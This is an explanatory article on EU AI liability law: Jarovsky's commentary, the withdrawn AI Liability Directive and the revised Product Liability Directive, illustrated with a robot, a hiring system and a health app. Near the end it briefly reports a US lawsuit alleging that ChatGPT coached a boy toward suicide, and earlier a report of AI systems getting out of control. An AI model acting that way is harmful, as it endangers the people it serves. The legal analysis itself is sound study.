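# Luiza Jarovsky on AI liability and the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

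## Who Luiza Jarovsky is and what AI liability means

Luiza Jarovsky is a lawyer who writes about artificial intelligence law, chiefly in Luiza's Newsletter, which she emails about twice a week. AI liability concerns who must pay when an AI system causes injury or other loss. The European Union has settled this only in part. Its executive, the European Commission, proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims for such harm easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software. The EU's best-known AI law, the AI Act, is separate from these liability rules. It sets duties for companies that make and use AI, and regulators can fine those that break them.

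### Jarovsky's work and readers

Jarovsky came to AI from privacy law. She earned a law degree from the University of São Paulo and a master's degree from Tel Aviv University, where she stayed for a doctorate on data protection. An early biography from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, also lists six years as a practising lawyer, mostly for start-ups, and a 2021 award from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. She later co-founded the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy, which trains people whose jobs involve AI rules.

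Her newsletter grew quickly. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists 20,550 subscribers at the 96th edition. An undated entry in another directory, Sidestack's *Luiza's Newsletter*, lists 41,000 in more than 155 countries. By about April 2026, a date estimated from the issue numbers in Reletter's *Luiza's Newsletter* entry, the figure had passed 92,000 and the academy had taught more than 1,400 people. These are her own counts, and not everyone who subscribes to a free newsletter reads it. *Katalina Hernandez's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes the audience as mostly lawyers in data and technology, and ranks Jarovsky among the most influential people in corporate AI governance.

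Jarovsky publishes explainers on new rules, opinion pieces, interviews with researchers and a podcast, whose latest episode on PodcastAI, from May 2024, discusses the AI Act. Much of her work is behind a paywall. Sidestack lists a price of $12 a month for the edition that carries what she calls "my critical analyses of AI compliance and regulation topics", and all four spring 2026 issues in the Reletter entry are labelled "Paid". *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a free explainer dated 2 December 2026, sets out two rules that took effect that day and the fines for breaking them. It bears on liability only indirectly, since it covers what a company may owe a regulator but not what it may owe a victim. Her views on compensation are harder to find in public than her views on regulation, probably in part because of the paywall.

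In her self-description, reproduced in Newsletterly's entry for *Luiza's Newsletter*, Jarovsky says she wants to make sure "that humans remain at the center of AI policies and laws". She thinks most people do not know how AI will affect them, and her long list of its dangers includes opacity and lack of control. Someone could hold all these views and still prefer either strong regulators or lawsuits.

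### One accident

Suppose a supermarket cleans its floors with a robot that steers itself using AI. The robot swings into a busy aisle, hits a shopper and breaks her wrist. She misses a month of work and pays for physiotherapy. The robotics firm that built it sells it under its own name. A second company supplied the software that recognises obstacles, and the supermarket chose the robot's hours and speed.

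Compensation goes to the shopper to make up for her losses, such as lost wages, physiotherapy and perhaps pain. A fine goes to the state, and its size depends on the breach and the company that committed it. Either can happen without the other. A regulator may fine the robotics firm for missing paperwork even if nobody has been near the robot, and a court may award the shopper damages even if no regulator ever opens a case.

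She cannot claim against the robot. In *Autonomia AI a odpowiedzialność człowieka*, a column in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, Kulikowska-Gruszecka (2026) points out that an AI system has no legal personality, that it owns nothing, and that the law cannot ascribe fault to it. Some person or company has to answer for what the robot did, and the law has two main ways of deciding who.

Under fault-based liability, a defendant pays only if it breached a duty of care, which roughly means it took less care than the law expects of someone in its position. If the manual said to run the robot at night and the manager ran it on Saturday afternoon, the shopper has a good case against the supermarket. Careful use of AI is harder to define than this example suggests. Kulikowska-Gruszecka says it requires real control over the system, proper records and a readiness to question its output. A supermarket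 that did all this would owe the shopper nothing for her broken wrist under a fault rule.

Under strict liability, taking care is no defence. The robotics firm might have tested the machine for two years and still have to pay. But liability is not automatic, because strict rules have their own conditions. The revised Product Liability Directive, for example, still requires the injured person to prove that the product was defective.

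Supporters of fault rules argue that a company that did everything right should not have to pay, and that the threat of having to pay anyway may keep useful products off the market. Opponents reply that the supermarket and the robotics firm earn money from the robot and can insure against accidents, whereas the shopper was only buying milk. Under a fault rule, when nobody was careless, she bears the cost of the accident, and AI may well make such accidents more common.

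The AI Act calls the robotics firm the provider, because it supplies the system under its own name, and the supermarket the deployer, because it uses the system professionally. Someone who runs the same robot at home for private purposes is not a deployer, and the shopper is neither a provider nor a deployer. Their legal obligations can differ considerably. Jarovsky's explainer gives the example of a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if such images are the system's purpose, or if the design makes them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and there are no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system in order to make them. These are the AI Act's categories, however, and a court hearing a claim for damages does not have to divide responsibility in the same way.

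### Why the claim is hard to prove

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a claim. In a civil case, it normally falls on the person who sues, so if the shopper and the supermarket give equally believable accounts, the shopper loses her claim.

In a fault claim she has to prove her injury, the breach of a duty of care, and causation, meaning that the breach led to the injury. Suppose she finds out that the supermarket had skipped a software update. If the update only changed how the battery charges, the robot would have hit her anyway, so skipping it did not cause her injury, even if that was careless.

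Causation in a claim involving an AI system can be split into two links. The first is between the robot's movement and the broken wrist, which security camera footage may settle quickly. The second is between someone's carelessness and the robot's movement, and this is where claims are likely to fail. The AI Liability Directive would have addressed this second link. As the law firm Wiggin explains, it would have created a rebuttable presumption connecting the defendant's fault with the AI system's output, which means the court would have taken that connection as true unless the defendant disproved it. The Commission proposed the directive because of AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity, each of which creates a different problem for the shopper.

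Opacity is the best known. An engineer can read an ordinary program and find the instruction that made the machine turn left. The robot's steering may instead depend on a neural network, a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, and no single number means "turn into the aisle". An expert can test how the robot behaves under different conditions, but this takes money and access to the system, which the robotics firm controls. The analysis could cost more than a claim for a broken wrist is worth.

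Autonomy makes the breach harder to identify, because nobody at either company chose that turn. The robotics firm can say that it tested the machine thoroughly and that this situation never came up, the supermarket can say that it followed the manual, and both may be right. The difficulty grows with systems that act more freely than a floor cleaner. McCabe (2026), in *A IA se rebelou, saiu de controle e causou estragos*, a New York Times report that the Brazilian news site InfoMoney ran in Portuguese, describes wide support for holding AI companies accountable when their systems get out of control. The report also describes warnings from legal experts that existing law may be harder to apply to such cases than it seems.

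These systems are also complex, in large part because many companies contribute to them. The obstacle software may have missed the shopper, or detected her but passed the information on too late, or the supermarket's speed setting may have left no room to brake. Each company has a reason to blame another. *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* (Charles, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on negligence claims, identifies a problem that discussions of opacity tend to miss. When one automated system acts on another's output and no human reviews the handover, evidence linking the harm to someone's carelessness may never have been recorded. Opening a company's files, which helps when the company is withholding evidence, would not help in that case.

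Some AI claims can succeed. The shopper is in a fairly strong position because she knows that a robot hit her and whose shop it was, and courts in many countries will infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it. A job applicant whom screening software wrongly rejects is much worse off. She may not know that software was involved, and she has no visible accident to use as evidence.

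### What the AI Act does and does not give a victim

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (Marques da Silva, 2025, *Will loss of AI-specific liability rules leave victims without redress?*). The first bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed that August. Transparency duties took effect in August 2026, but providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks identifying their output as AI-generated. The ban on non-consensual sexual images took effect the same day.

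The main duties for high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest rules short of a ban, have not yet taken effect. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

Jarovsky puts the maximum fine for violating the new ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000. The fine for failing to mark AI output is up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. If a woman's colleague uses an app to make a fake nude picture of her, the app's provider may be fined under the ban, but the AI Act gives her no right to any of the money.

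Like anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act, she can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The authority can investigate and demand changes, but it cannot order the company to compensate her. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems as the basis for a decision that seriously affects them. The rejected job applicant could ask the employer what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The answer might give her a starting point for a discrimination claim. This right doesn't help the shopper, because a robot running into her is not a decision about her in the sense the Act intends.

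Jarovsky started in privacy law, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people claim compensation from an organisation that harms them by breaking the regulation's rules. The AI Act includes no such right and leaves compensation to other laws. It can still help a claimant indirectly, because some national courts treat the breach of a statutory duty as evidence of carelessness, or as carelessness in itself. But a breach does not prove that the carelessness caused the harm, and claimants cannot rely on breaches of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until those duties take effect.

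The AI Liability Directive was supposed to fill some of this gap. The law firm Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* page describes its aim as giving people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would abandon the proposal and formally withdrew it that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* record. If the shopper sues the supermarket for carelessness, the country she was shopping in still determines how much she has to prove and how much help she gets in proving it.

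## Proving fault: the AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

It is unclear what Jarovsky thinks of the AI Liability Directive, including whether she wanted it saved or thinks EU law is simpler without it. Her self-description on Newsletterly does not mention it. Newsroom America, a news site that publishes one-sentence summaries of some of her newsletters, reports that in December 2025 she forecast more legal action against AI, and in March 2026 she called for bold decisions by elected authorities. None of its summaries from then until October 2026 concerns the directive. But they all postdate the withdrawal, and she may have discussed the proposal earlier or for paying subscribers.

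The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives the full text of the proposal's last version, from July 2024. The directive would have left most of each country's liability law alone, including the definition of fault, the losses a victim can recover and the deadline for suing. It would have helped claimants by giving them access to evidence and making causation easier to prove. The Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof altogether because it feared that a higher risk of liability would put companies off AI.

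### Getting the evidence

The AI Act requires companies to keep records about high-risk AI systems, but it gives an injured person no right to see them. Under Article 3 of the directive, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer to hand over those records. Someone still deciding whether to sue would first have had to ask the company for them. If it refused, she could have asked a court to order their release, but she would have needed enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.

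The court could have ordered disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, such as the part of a data set that would prove a particular breach. To protect trade secrets, it could have limited who read the documents or attended the hearing. Once the claimant had sued, she could have asked the court to order the company to preserve evidence. She could have obtained records from a company she was not suing, but only after making every proportionate attempt to get them from the defendant.

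A defendant that disobeyed such an order would have faced a rebuttable presumption that it had committed the breach of duty the evidence was meant to prove. If the claimant wanted test results to show that testing was inadequate, the court would have treated the testing as inadequate unless the defendant proved otherwise. Hiding a bad record would therefore have gained the defendant little. But the presumption applied only to defendants who disobeyed a court, so a company could have ignored the victim's first letter without this penalty. Because a court could demand only evidence that the company had, Article 3 also would not have helped with the unrecorded handovers between automated systems that Charles describes.

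### Linking the fault to the output

Article 4 would have let the court presume the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, on three conditions.

The claimant had to establish the defendant's fault, either by proving it or by relying on the presumption against a defendant that withheld evidence. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. In the supermarket shopper's case, ignoring the robot's safety instructions would count, but failing to file a form with an authority would not.

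It also had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. The Commission's example is a system that causes damage outside the area where it is allowed to operate. If the manual ruled out the dairy aisle and the robot hit the shopper there, she would have met this condition easily. Finally, she had to prove that the output caused her damage, meaning that the robot's turn broke her wrist.

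The presumption would therefore have spared her only one step, having an expert reconstruct why the robot turned, but that step is often the most expensive. The supermarket could have rebutted the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the accident, as with the skipped battery update.

For high-risk systems the rules were stricter about what counted as fault. A claimant suing a provider could rely only on certain breaches of the AI Act:

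- training the system on data that fell short of the Act's quality standards
- designing it without enough transparency
- designing it so that people could not oversee it effectively
- failing to make it accurate, robust and secure enough
- failing to correct or recall it promptly.

Deployers could be at fault for ignoring the instructions for use, feeding the system unsuitable data, failing to monitor it or breaching other duties of care. The court could not apply the presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. This gave companies a reason to keep good records and share them.

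For AI systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. Article 3 did not cover these systems, so someone harmed by an ordinary chatbot would have had no new right to the company's records. She might have had help with causation, but only after proving the company's fault. Private users had more protection as defendants. The presumption would not have applied to a person who simply switched on a cleaning robot at home, as the maker intended.

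### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for an engineering job, meets every requirement in the advertisement, and is rejected four minutes later. A man she knows, with the same degree and less experience, gets an interview. She suspects that the employer's screening software, built by another company, learned from the employer's past hires, nearly all of them men. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) uses discrimination in recruitment as its example of a claim that the directive would have made simpler.

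Under the directive, she would first have asked both companies for the log of her application and any tests of how the software treats men and women. If they refused, she could have taken her CV, the rejection email and the man's account to a court, and the judge would have decided whether her claim was plausible enough to order the companies to disclose the records. Suppose they did, and the records showed that the software company had trained its system on ten years of hiring decisions without checking them for bias. That may well have breached the AI Act's data requirements. If she had already sued the company and it defied the order, the court would have presumed the breach.

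The data requirements are partly meant to prevent discrimination, so this is the kind of breach that can support the presumption, and the skewed data probably influenced the scores that women received. The court could then presume that the breach led to her low score. The software company might try to rebut this by rerunning her application under a man's name. But an unchanged score would prove little if the software had used another factor that differs between men and women, such as career breaks.

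She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her a loss. If 200 people applied for one job, she would probably not have got it even if the system had been fair. National law would have decided whether she could recover anything for a lost chance or for the insult.

A more awkward limit appears in a recital, an introductory paragraph of the proposal, which excludes harm that results from a human decision when the AI system only gave advice. The Commission argued that a victim can then trace the harm to a person, so causation is no harder to prove than usual. If a recruiter had looked at the applicant's score before rejecting her, the employer could have argued that the directive did not apply. This could have excluded many hiring claims, because employers often use software to rank candidates for a person to review. The Commission's argument is unconvincing in these cases, because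 it may be easy to identify the recruiter but hard to prove that a biased score changed the recruiter's mind. A rejection after four minutes is an easier case, because it probably involved no human.

Without the directive, the job applicant is in a better position against the employer than the shopper is against the supermarket. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none, and she does not have to show carelessness. Her difficulty is getting those facts. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a software job, had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against it. The directive would have given the job applicant a way to obtain the records. It would also have given her a more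 promising claim against the software company, which equality law may not cover because it was not the one hiring.

### From proposal to withdrawal

In 2020 the European Parliament passed a resolution by Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. When the Commission consulted the public the following year, it received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate, but easier rules of proof had more support, particularly among smaller firms. The Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 included easier rules of proof and left strict liability to a review five years after the new rules took effect.

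Work on the directive then paused until the AI Act was finished. In July 2024 the Commission circulated a version that matched the finished Act and, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI. That September, a study for Parliament recommended going further by covering general-purpose AI and replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for all software, according to the European Parliament record.

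On 21 January 2025 Voss, who was by then in charge of the proposal in Parliament, set out a timetable with a final parliamentary vote in February 2026. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) treated the timetable as a sign of renewed momentum. Three weeks later, on 11 February, the Commission adopted a 2025 work programme that listed the directive for withdrawal. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and promised to consider another proposal or a different approach. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025, the date of the notice in the EU's Official Journal.

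Even if Voss had kept to his timetable, no one, including the job applicant, could have used the directive before 2028. Member states would have had two years to write it into national law, and it would have covered only harm that occurred after that deadline.

### Why the Commission gave up

The Commission's phrase "no foreseeable agreement" was a prediction, made when negotiations had barely begun. National governments had held only preliminary discussions, and Voss had not yet published his draft report. Poland, which chaired the governments' meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing.

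It had some grounds for the prediction. Bird & Bird describes a general lack of interest among governments and open indifference among diplomats. People also questioned whether the directive was necessary, since the EU was revising its product liability rules to cover software. Voss himself worried about the overlap in July 2024, although he thought enough gaps remained to justify continuing. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* says the proposal was "always on shaky ground in Europe". In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the committee in charge to propose its rejection.

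The overlap was only partial, because the directive would have covered anyone at fault, including an employer that misused perfectly good software.

Internal politics may explain the timing of the Commission's withdrawal better than the indifference of governments, which had lasted for years. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, pushed strongly for the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify rules for business. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was not fully committed to defending it.

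IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that Voss blamed industry lobbying. Others suspected American pressure. US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris on the day the Commission adopted its programme. Virkkunen denied that the United States had influenced the decision. The speech itself is a poor explanation, since the Commission is unlikely to have rewritten its plans for the year within hours. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but says the proposal's prospects were already poor. Earlier and quieter pressure could have mattered, but it is hard for anyone outside the Commission to tell how much.

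### Whether it was worth saving

CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, called the withdrawal "a positive and welcome development" in a statement that Coulter quotes in the business publication Sifted. It cited serious concerns among companies, governments and members of Parliament.

Some academics had criticised the directive for the opposite reason. In a 2024 article on the directive and generative AI, Noto La Diega and Bezerra argue that its focus on fault and narrow scope made it inadequate. They doubt that making claims easier to prove would be enough when language models behave unpredictably, and think the dangers of AI could justify strict liability across the EU. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology law at Oxford, also thought the proposal too weak. These criticisms support a stronger law rather than no law. In April 2025 the European consumer group BEUC and other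 organisations wrote to the Commission asking for new AI liability rules.

Supporters also claimed that the directive would be good for business. Lagodinsky (2025), a Green member of Parliament, argued in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* that the Commission's "so-called simplification" would harm both competitiveness and consumers. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner told the law firm Simmons & Simmons that the EU had counted on trust in its AI to stimulate demand, and that a clear route to compensation was part of that plan. A 2020 survey that the Commission cites provides some evidence for this view. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and companies have since adopted AI in large numbers without the directive.

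The critics were right that the presumption of causation was weak, since a claimant could not use it until she had established fault. The disclosure rules were more valuable because the job applicant's main problem is that she cannot see the records. A court order to disclose them, with a real penalty for disobedience, would have done much to solve that.

### One minimum or 27 sets of rules

Voss warned that the withdrawal would leave "a fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems" that would suffocate European start-ups. Nannini makes the same argument at greater length in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, concluding that removing common liability rules makes the law more complicated. But in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, some people in the industry said the decision could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation".

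The two sides are considering different burdens on companies. The withdrawal leaves a company with one fewer EU law to consider, but when it sells abroad, the law of the country where the harm occurs normally governs a claim against it. A Portuguese firm that sells screening software in ten countries may therefore have to understand ten sets of liability rules. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, mainly by reducing this kind of uncertainty.

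Voss and Nannini are right about the cost, but the directive would have removed only part of it. It would have set minimum common rules on evidence and causation, leaving the 27 existing national systems in place. Countries would have kept their own definitions of fault, time limits and rules for dividing liability among several companies. They could also have kept or adopted rules more generous to victims.

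The argument is stronger for laws that countries have not yet written. The Commission predicted that without EU rules, member states would adopt their own, and noted that the national AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned plans to clarify liability.

Italy has started to do so. Its September 2025 AI law requires the government to write decrees that protect people harmed by AI, if necessary with special rules on the burden of proof, and the 2026 drafts cover disclosure of evidence. If these rules take effect, a rejected applicant in Milan may obtain records that an applicant in Vienna cannot, and a software company with customers in both cities will have to prepare for both procedures. The Commission predicted such differences, but Italy is only one country and could have gone beyond the directive's minimum even if the directive had been adopted.

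The Commission could use a non-binding recommendation to try to align national laws. Marques da Silva reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of Parliament, doubts that this would work. The Commission had doubted it too, writing in the memorandum accompanying its proposal that countries are reluctant to coordinate private law reforms and that a recommendation would probably not produce consistent results. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Virkkunen was still saying in October 2026 that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous AI agents, while Voss, Benifei and other members of Parliament pointed to gaps in the law.

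## Liability without fault: the revised Product Liability Directive

Jarovsky does not appear to have said publicly whether the revised Product Liability Directive makes up for the loss of the AI Liability Directive. The Commission introduced the two together in 2022, so it did not originally treat either as a replacement for the other. Members of the European Parliament have since split over whether to bring back AI liability rules, with one Green member saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

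Product liability law has dealt with defective goods such as exploding chargers since 1985, and the revised directive applies much the same law to software. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

Suppose a retired man with a bad back pays €6 a month for a health app and asks it how many painkillers he can take. The app's answer is three times the maximum daily dose. He takes that much for two days and spends a week in hospital with liver damage. A Canadian firm developed the app using another company's language model, and a German pharmacy chain sells it in Germany under its own brand. The app went on sale in February 2027.

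### Software as a product

Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers have until now disagreed about whether software is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question by including software in its definition of a product. The definition applies whether the software runs on the user's device or a remote server, and whether the user buys it or subscribes. Anyone who is the provider of an AI system under the AI Act is also a manufacturer under the directive.

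The app would be a product even if it were free, provided the company supplied it in the course of business. The exemption for open-source software covers only software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who writes a dosage calculator and publishes the code is not liable for its mistakes, but the Canadian firm is liable for them if it builds the calculator into its app. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does taking users' personal data for anything beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exemption.

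### What makes software defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Frequent crashes don't necessarily make an app unsafe. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so neither the patient's complete trust in the app nor his daughter's distrust of it matters. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the needs of the intended users and any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration.

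An on-screen warning to consult a doctor would not protect the pharmacy chain, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. However, one wrong answer does not prove a defect. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) cautions that some software errors are largely unavoidable, and leaves it to national courts to decide whether people may expect, for example, a skin cancer app to make none. It is also unsettled whether courts may weigh the cost of making a product safer against the benefit. The patient has a strong case either way, since the correct dose is printed on the packet and having the app check it would have cost little.

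Software also changes after it is sold. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has that control. If the app gave correct doses in February and an update in May introduced the error, the Canadian firm remains liable. It is also liable if the app picked up the error by learning from its users, because a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for that behaviour.

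The directive makes manufacturers pay if the lack of an update leaves a product unsafe and someone gets hurt, though it does not oblige anyone to supply updates. If a hacker used an unpatched security hole to alter the app's doses, the hacker's involvement would not reduce what the firm owes the patient. But if the firm had offered a patch and the patient had carelessly ignored it, a court could reduce or refuse compensation.

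### Whom he can sue

The patient can sue the pharmacy chain even though it wrote none of the code, because a company that puts its name on a product presents itself as the manufacturer. He can also sue the Canadian firm as the developer. The company behind the language model is liable too if its model was defective and made the app defective, unless it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions.

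Suing a manufacturer outside the EU is expensive, so the directive also lets the injured person claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither is in the EU, he can claim from a company that handles at least two of the product's warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. A shop or other distributor becomes liable if no such defendant can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of his request. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that make it look as if they are the seller.

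Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product safety law does not define a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also create a new hazard, change the existing one or raise the risk. A clinic that retrained a fitness chatbot to recommend drug doses and offered it to patients would probably qualify. The clinic could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product its changes had not affected.

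When several companies are liable, the patient can recover full compensation from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree in advance not to recover any of that compensation from the software company. The agreement does not affect the patient's claim against either company.

### Which losses count

Only people can claim, not companies, and Article 6 limits them to three kinds of damage:

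- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.

The patient's liver damage is a personal injury, so he can recover his medical costs and other resulting financial losses. He can also recover for pain if national law allows it. If the app had instead made him anxious for a month, he would need evidence of a recognised medical condition.

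The directive's rules on data are stricter than those on property. It covers a laptop used for both work and family photographs, but not a file used for both work and personal purposes. Someone who can restore a file from a backup for free may have no loss to claim. Leaks don't count as destruction and fall under data protection law instead. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage, which makes small claims more worthwhile.

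The directive does not cover financial loss without such damage. According to *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

### Getting evidence and using presumptions

Article 9 lets the patient obtain relevant evidence from the company once he has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. His screenshots and hospital records should be enough. He might ask for the app's safety tests, its records of his conversation and other users' complaints about doses. As under the withdrawn directive, the court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also order the company to present complicated material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling a new document. The company could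 also ask for his medical history if it showed a need for it.

Unlike the withdrawn directive's disclosure rules, Article 9 covers all products, not just high-risk AI, but it leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law. A claimant in a country with weak early-disclosure rules may therefore have to risk the cost of suing before learning whether the case is strong.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence. It must also presume this if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The directive gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The European Law Institute observes that applying the malfunction presumption requires some idea of what the product should never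 do. Recommending three times the maximum dose would probably count.

If the patient establishes the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage when the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Liver damage after an overdose of a painkiller known to harm the liver should easily meet this test.

Article 10(4) helps in harder cases. Suppose the app had recommended a normal dose that was dangerous only in combination with his heart medicine, and the experts disagreed about why it had missed the interaction. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, whichever he shows to be likely. He must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but he does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard.

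The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but they still go further than the withdrawn directive's presumption because they do not depend on anyone's fault. For someone with a physical injury, the revised directive is usually better than the withdrawn one would have been.

### Defences and disclaimers

Under the best-known defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible while the product was on the market and in its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The Canadian firm could argue that no test would have revealed the unusual wording that triggered the wrong dose. But developers have known for years that language models give confident wrong answers, so the firm would struggle to show that this kind of defect was undiscoverable.

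Countries can restrict this defence. The law firm Reed Smith's survey of national laws, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Hungary limits it for medicines used as instructed. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market, or that complying with the law caused the defect. The pharmacy chain has a better chance of reducing the patient's compensation by arguing that he ignored the dose on the packet. A court would have to decide whether he was careless to believe an app that a pharmacy had sold him for this purpose.

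Under Article 15, a clause in the chain's terms of use that caps its liability at €50, or that says the app is for entertainment only and excludes liability, has no effect on his claim. National law cannot cap the amount either.

A claimant has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

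### Whether a chatbot's words can be a defect

The pharmacy chain may argue that its app gave the patient only information. The directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, with e-books and media files as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

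The European Law Institute, an association that proposes improvements to European law, argues that this protection should cover information that software merely displays, but not information that it generates. If a social media platform displays a user's horseradish recipe that contains a typing error, the platform would be protected, like the newspaper. If the platform's AI composes a recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform would be liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. It would also be liable if its badly trained AI passed over many correct recipes and selected only those with the wrong time.

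There is a second obstacle, because the directive covers software that people use over the internet but not services as such. The institute tentatively proposes to ask who is really using the software, much as a person who drives a car differs from one who takes a taxi. It would look at who:

- chose this software for the task
- decided when to use it
- entered the data
- checked the result first.

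The patient did all four, so the app is a product. If a pharmacist had consulted the app and passed on its answer, the pharmacist would have provided a service, although the app's developer could still be liable for the app. The institute considers a consumer companion chatbot clearly a product.

Its distinction between displaying and generating is hard to apply when a chatbot searches the web and quotes a page word for word. If choosing the wrong page is also a defect, very little of what a chatbot writes still counts as mere information, and the Court of Justice may not want to go that far. But the institute has the better argument on the patient's case, because the exclusion covers the content of files, and no file contained his answer until the app produced it.

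His claim could still fail because he took the pills himself, since national law decides whether a victim's own decision breaks the causal link. His position is reasonably good, because people are meant to follow the doses a dosage app gives them. Causation is harder to establish when a chatbot encourages suicide and the victim was also being bullied. In the United States, the parents of a boy who killed himself are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him. The institute expects similar claims in Europe, where the Court of Justice will probably have to settle whether the directive covers them.

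### Which products and which countries

Which directive applies depends on when the product reached the market, not when it caused harm. The 1985 directive continues to govern products placed on the EU market or first used before 9 December 2026, and the new rules govern later ones. The original text applied the new rules only to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", so neither directive covered products placed on the market that day. Reed Smith reports that a correction has changed the wording to after 8 December.

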